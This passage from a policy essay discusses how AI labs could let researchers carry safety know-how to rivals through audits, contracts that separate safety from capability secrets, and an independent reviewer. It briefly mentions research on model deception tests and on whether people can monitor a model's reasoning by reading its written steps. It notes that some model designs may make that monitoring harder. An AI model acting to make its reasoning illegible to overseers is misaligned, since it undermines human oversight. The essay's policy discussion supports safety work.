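The audits could still help know-how spread. A lab whose board expects an outside report on its controls has more reason to use what a newly hired safety researcher knows, instead of assigning them to a coding model. An auditor who inspects several labs will also learn which controls work best, and can recommend them to other labs without saying where they came from. The signatories' regular meetings on safety standards could spread methods more directly, but lawyers may limit what the companies tell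 one another there, for the reasons Felstead described.

### A contract that separates safety from capability

Non-competes and broad confidentiality terms cover everything a researcher knows. A lab could instead write a contract that let researchers use safety know-how at other labs and protected the rest. In London, the contract might waive the non-compete for anyone joining a rival to work on loss of control. In California, where there is no non-compete to waive, the contract would have to list exceptions to the duty of confidentiality. The deception researcher might be allowed to reuse methods for writing and scoring tests, but not to describe how the lab trained its models or how well unreleased ones had performed.

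Some cases would be easy to place on such a list, but Korbak and Balesni's work at OpenAI would not. They studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works through a problem. Some designs may make this harder. Rivals who want to agree not to use such designs need to know something about how they work, which may be what a lab most wants to hide. A list of subjects can't settle cases like this, so somebody has to judge them one at a time.

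If the lab decides what counts as a capability secret, it will be tempted to include anything useful. If the researcher decides, they may benefit from taking more to their next job, and they bear the legal risk of a mistake. A judge would be impartial but would usually rule only after the information had spread, and few researchers would risk a lawsuit to find out what they were allowed to share.

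An independent reviewer could decide sooner. The researcher would describe the know-how to the reviewer before leaving, and the contract could treat it as cleared if the reviewer did not object within, say, ten working days. If the lab kept the final say, the reviewer could have the right to state publicly that the lab had withheld safety know-how, and how important it was, without revealing it. The arrangement between Anthropic and METR suggests this addition, which would give the lab a reason to withhold less.

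The reviewer would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to tell a safety method from a capability secret. Most people with that knowledge work at the labs or used to. Because the reviewer's staff would see secrets from every lab, the labs would probably insist on a long wait before any of them could take a job at a competitor.
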